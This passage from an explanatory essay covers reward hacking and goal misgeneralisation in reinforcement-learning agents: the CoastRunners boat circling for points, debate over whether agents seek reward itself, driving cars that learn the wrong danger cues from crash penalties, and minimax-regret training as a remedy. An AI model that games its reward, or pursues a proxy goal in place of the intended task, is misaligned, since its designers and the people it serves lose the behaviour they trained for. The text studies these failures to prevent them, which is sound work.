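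Reward hacking doesn't settle whether an agent pursues reward itself or something that earns it. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners earned a high score, but it may have learned only to hit targets. To test whether it sought the score itself, someone would have to give it a way to raise the score without hitting anything and see whether the boat used it.

### Agents with memory and agents that plan

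In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay's claim to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning ahead in a model of the world. In the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer gwern argues that the claim can fail even for these methods.

In one example, an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without inputs learns to pull the left lever, and continues to pull it if the reward moves to the right lever after training. A network with a memory is trained in the same way, but it also receives its past rewards as input, and the reward switches levers many times during training. If the reward switches again after training, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes to the other, although its weights no longer change. A training method that does no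 planning has therefore produced a network that adapts when the reward moves.

This shows that the training method alone doesn't determine what an agent pursues. The example doesn't meet Turner's definition, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. It also requires giving the network its past rewards, which a driving policy may not receive. The nearest equivalent in driving is reward conditioning, as in Gigaflow, but that network may only have learned a range of driving styles and which reward weights go with each.

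The older picture of agents as reward maximisers fits planning agents better. Another contributor to the discussion gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It searches through possible moves, favouring those with a high estimated chance of winning and those it has explored less. It is rewarded for winning, so it maximises an estimate of its reward every time it moves. Seth Herd, who has studied reward in the brain, argues that capable agents will also plan this way and that better planners will pursue reward more consistently. He says his argument is based on theory, not experiments.

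An agent that plans can also go wrong, because it maximises an estimate of value that may be inaccurate. If the CoinRun agent had planned with its value function, it would still have ignored the coin, run to the wall and stopped there.

Some driving systems also use an explicit score to choose actions. For example, the fallback planner in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* looks one second ahead and optimises its score over that second. In a policy trained with PPO and used alone, the reward has no further role once training stops. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) also distinguishes learning, which ends with training, from choosing actions, which continues.

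In a review published below Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that agents aren't reward-seekers by definition, but he thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely. Whether a particular system seeks reward therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### What a crash penalty teaches

Suppose a car loses 10 points for every collision, and all the collisions in training are with upright cars that have stopped at junctions. The car could follow any of at least three rules and get the same return in training. These rules would lead it to behave differently when it meets a lorry lying on its side between two junctions, or passes a life-size picture of a car on a roadside billboard.

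| Rule the network has learned | Stopped car at a junction | Lorry on its side | Picture of a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid contact | Brakes | Brakes | Drives on |
| Brake for anything shaped like a car | Brakes | Hits it | Brakes needlessly |
| Brake at junctions | Brakes | Hits it | Drives on |

The crash penalty is correct in every case, since hitting the lorry would lose the car 10 points. A larger penalty would not help, because all three rules avoid every collision in training.

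Turner's account explains how the last two rules could arise. The penalty makes the agent less likely to accelerate in situations similar to those before a crash, and the network's features determine which situations count as similar. If the shape of a car is the easiest feature to detect, training may link braking to that shape.

Whether a planning car is safer depends on how far ahead it predicts, because it must predict contact with the lorry to subtract the 10 points. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 19 metres to stop. A planner that predicts one second ahead covers only 15 metres. If the lorry is 25 metres away, the planner predicts no contact and relies on its value function for anything beyond that second. A value function trained without examples of a lorry on its side may rate the road ahead as clear. One second later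 the lorry is 10 metres away, too close for the car to stop in time.

Explicit planning therefore helps if the planner looks far enough ahead to include the braking distance, or if the value function has also learned about unusual obstacles. Otherwise a planning car can fail in the same way as one that reacts to cues.

The CoinRun experiment doesn't show whether its agent had learned to avoid death or only to avoid obstacles with particular shapes. A collision ended the level, so the agent had a reason to avoid obstacles, and it still did so after the coin had moved. But the test levels had the same kinds of obstacle as the training levels, so either rule would have led to the same behaviour.

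*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) comes closer to testing danger cues. An agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, and the goal and lava were in the same places in every training episode. Its policy was a decision tree, a set of rules that people can read, and they could see from the rules that it had learned to solve that one layout instead of the general task. But because the layout never changed, the agent may have just memorised a route, which Langosco and colleagues would count as a failure of skill.

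In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a car collided more often among cautious drivers than among copies of itself. It might have learned to avoid hitting only the kind of traffic it knew. But it also reached its goal less often among the cautious drivers, so a loss of skill could explain much of the change. A clearer test would vary the obstacle while keeping the rest of the traffic the same, and would count both missed dangers and needless braking.

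### Training on the cases where the agent falls short

More varied training is the most direct remedy, but the cases that matter may be too rare for ordinary training to correct the agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse this problem and propose choosing training levels by regret:

regret = best possible return in a level − the agent's return in that level.

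Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in all but 10 of 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, while the best policy averages 1. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 points of the best, it may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later levels, the mouse's average falls to 0.1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a general proof that training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal if α is no larger than ε. Here α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return, and ε is how far below the best average return training may stop.

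Minimax regret training is instead meant to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. An adversary, usually another program, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. For the mouse that runs to the corner, the adversary would pick only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is 1 point. A mouse that can see the whole maze could achieve zero regret in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. If training gets within 0.02 points of that, the mouse loses at most 0.02 points on average in any mixture of those levels.

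An adversary that picks levels by regret leaves out scenes where every policy crashes, such as a boxed-in car with a lorry about to hit it from behind. These scenes have zero regret, and the car can learn nothing from them. An adversary that picked the levels with the lowest return would choose them. The scene with the overturned lorry has high regret because a better driver would have stopped.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in small mazes. Agents given ordinary training on random levels pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended one, both in the task with cheese in a corner and in the task with keys and chests. When the substitute goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough for agents to learn the intended goal. In the corner task, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal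 with 1% of such levels, and some of the methods needed fewer.

The strongest method also edited levels to create similar ones, and it used the exact value of the best possible return. It generalised correctly in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing levels, down to one in 100,000. If revealing levels never occur, the method needs edits that can create them.

In practice, nobody knows the best possible return in advance. The usual estimate for a level is the highest return the agent has achieved there, which is too low if the agent has never found a good solution. In the keys and chests task, the level-editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Estimating the best possible return in dense traffic would probably be harder. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in rare situations, where inverse reward design treats it as uncertain.

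Other proposals change the agent or the feedback it receives:

- *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that continues to learn on levels with moved coins, without any reward information there, and reports that it generalises correctly.
- *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) resumes a maze agent's training with a reward learned from a language model's preferences.
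- *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a planning agent a separate estimator that can reject unsuitable targets before the agent pursues them.

Training on varied maps doesn't always teach an agent every skill it needs. In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a robot trained on several kinds of map had the highest average success rate, but it still ran out of time in 19.1% of mazes. It had learned to avoid collisions but not to commit to a long detour when the direct path was blocked. Of the changes tested, showing the robot the direction of the next point on a planned path helped most.

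### Goals left over from earlier training

The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Most then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent's choices between 276 pairs of objects, often including ones it had never trained on, in 100 mazes per pair.

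The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and predicted choices from the difference between two scores, using the same formula that is used to learn rewards from comparisons. In 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' mouse chose colour over shape. This may be because a thin diagonal line is harder to recognise than a cross or a ring. The agent also remained attracted to features of the first object after training on the second. If both objects were red, for example, the attraction to red grew stronger and the agent learned less about the second object's shape. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

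Brown and Young then predicted these preferences from the training history alone. Their method represents an agent by a few numbers, such as its attraction to red or to crosses, and simulates how reward would change those numbers at each stage of training. The method also worked on kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it.

If cars behave similarly, the early stages of training deserve as much attention as the final reward. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a lenient crash penalty, but habits learned at that stage might survive in situations that later training rarely covers. To test this, researchers could train two cars, one with the full penalty throughout and one that starts with a lenient penalty and finishes on the full one, and compare their crashes in traffic that is new to both.
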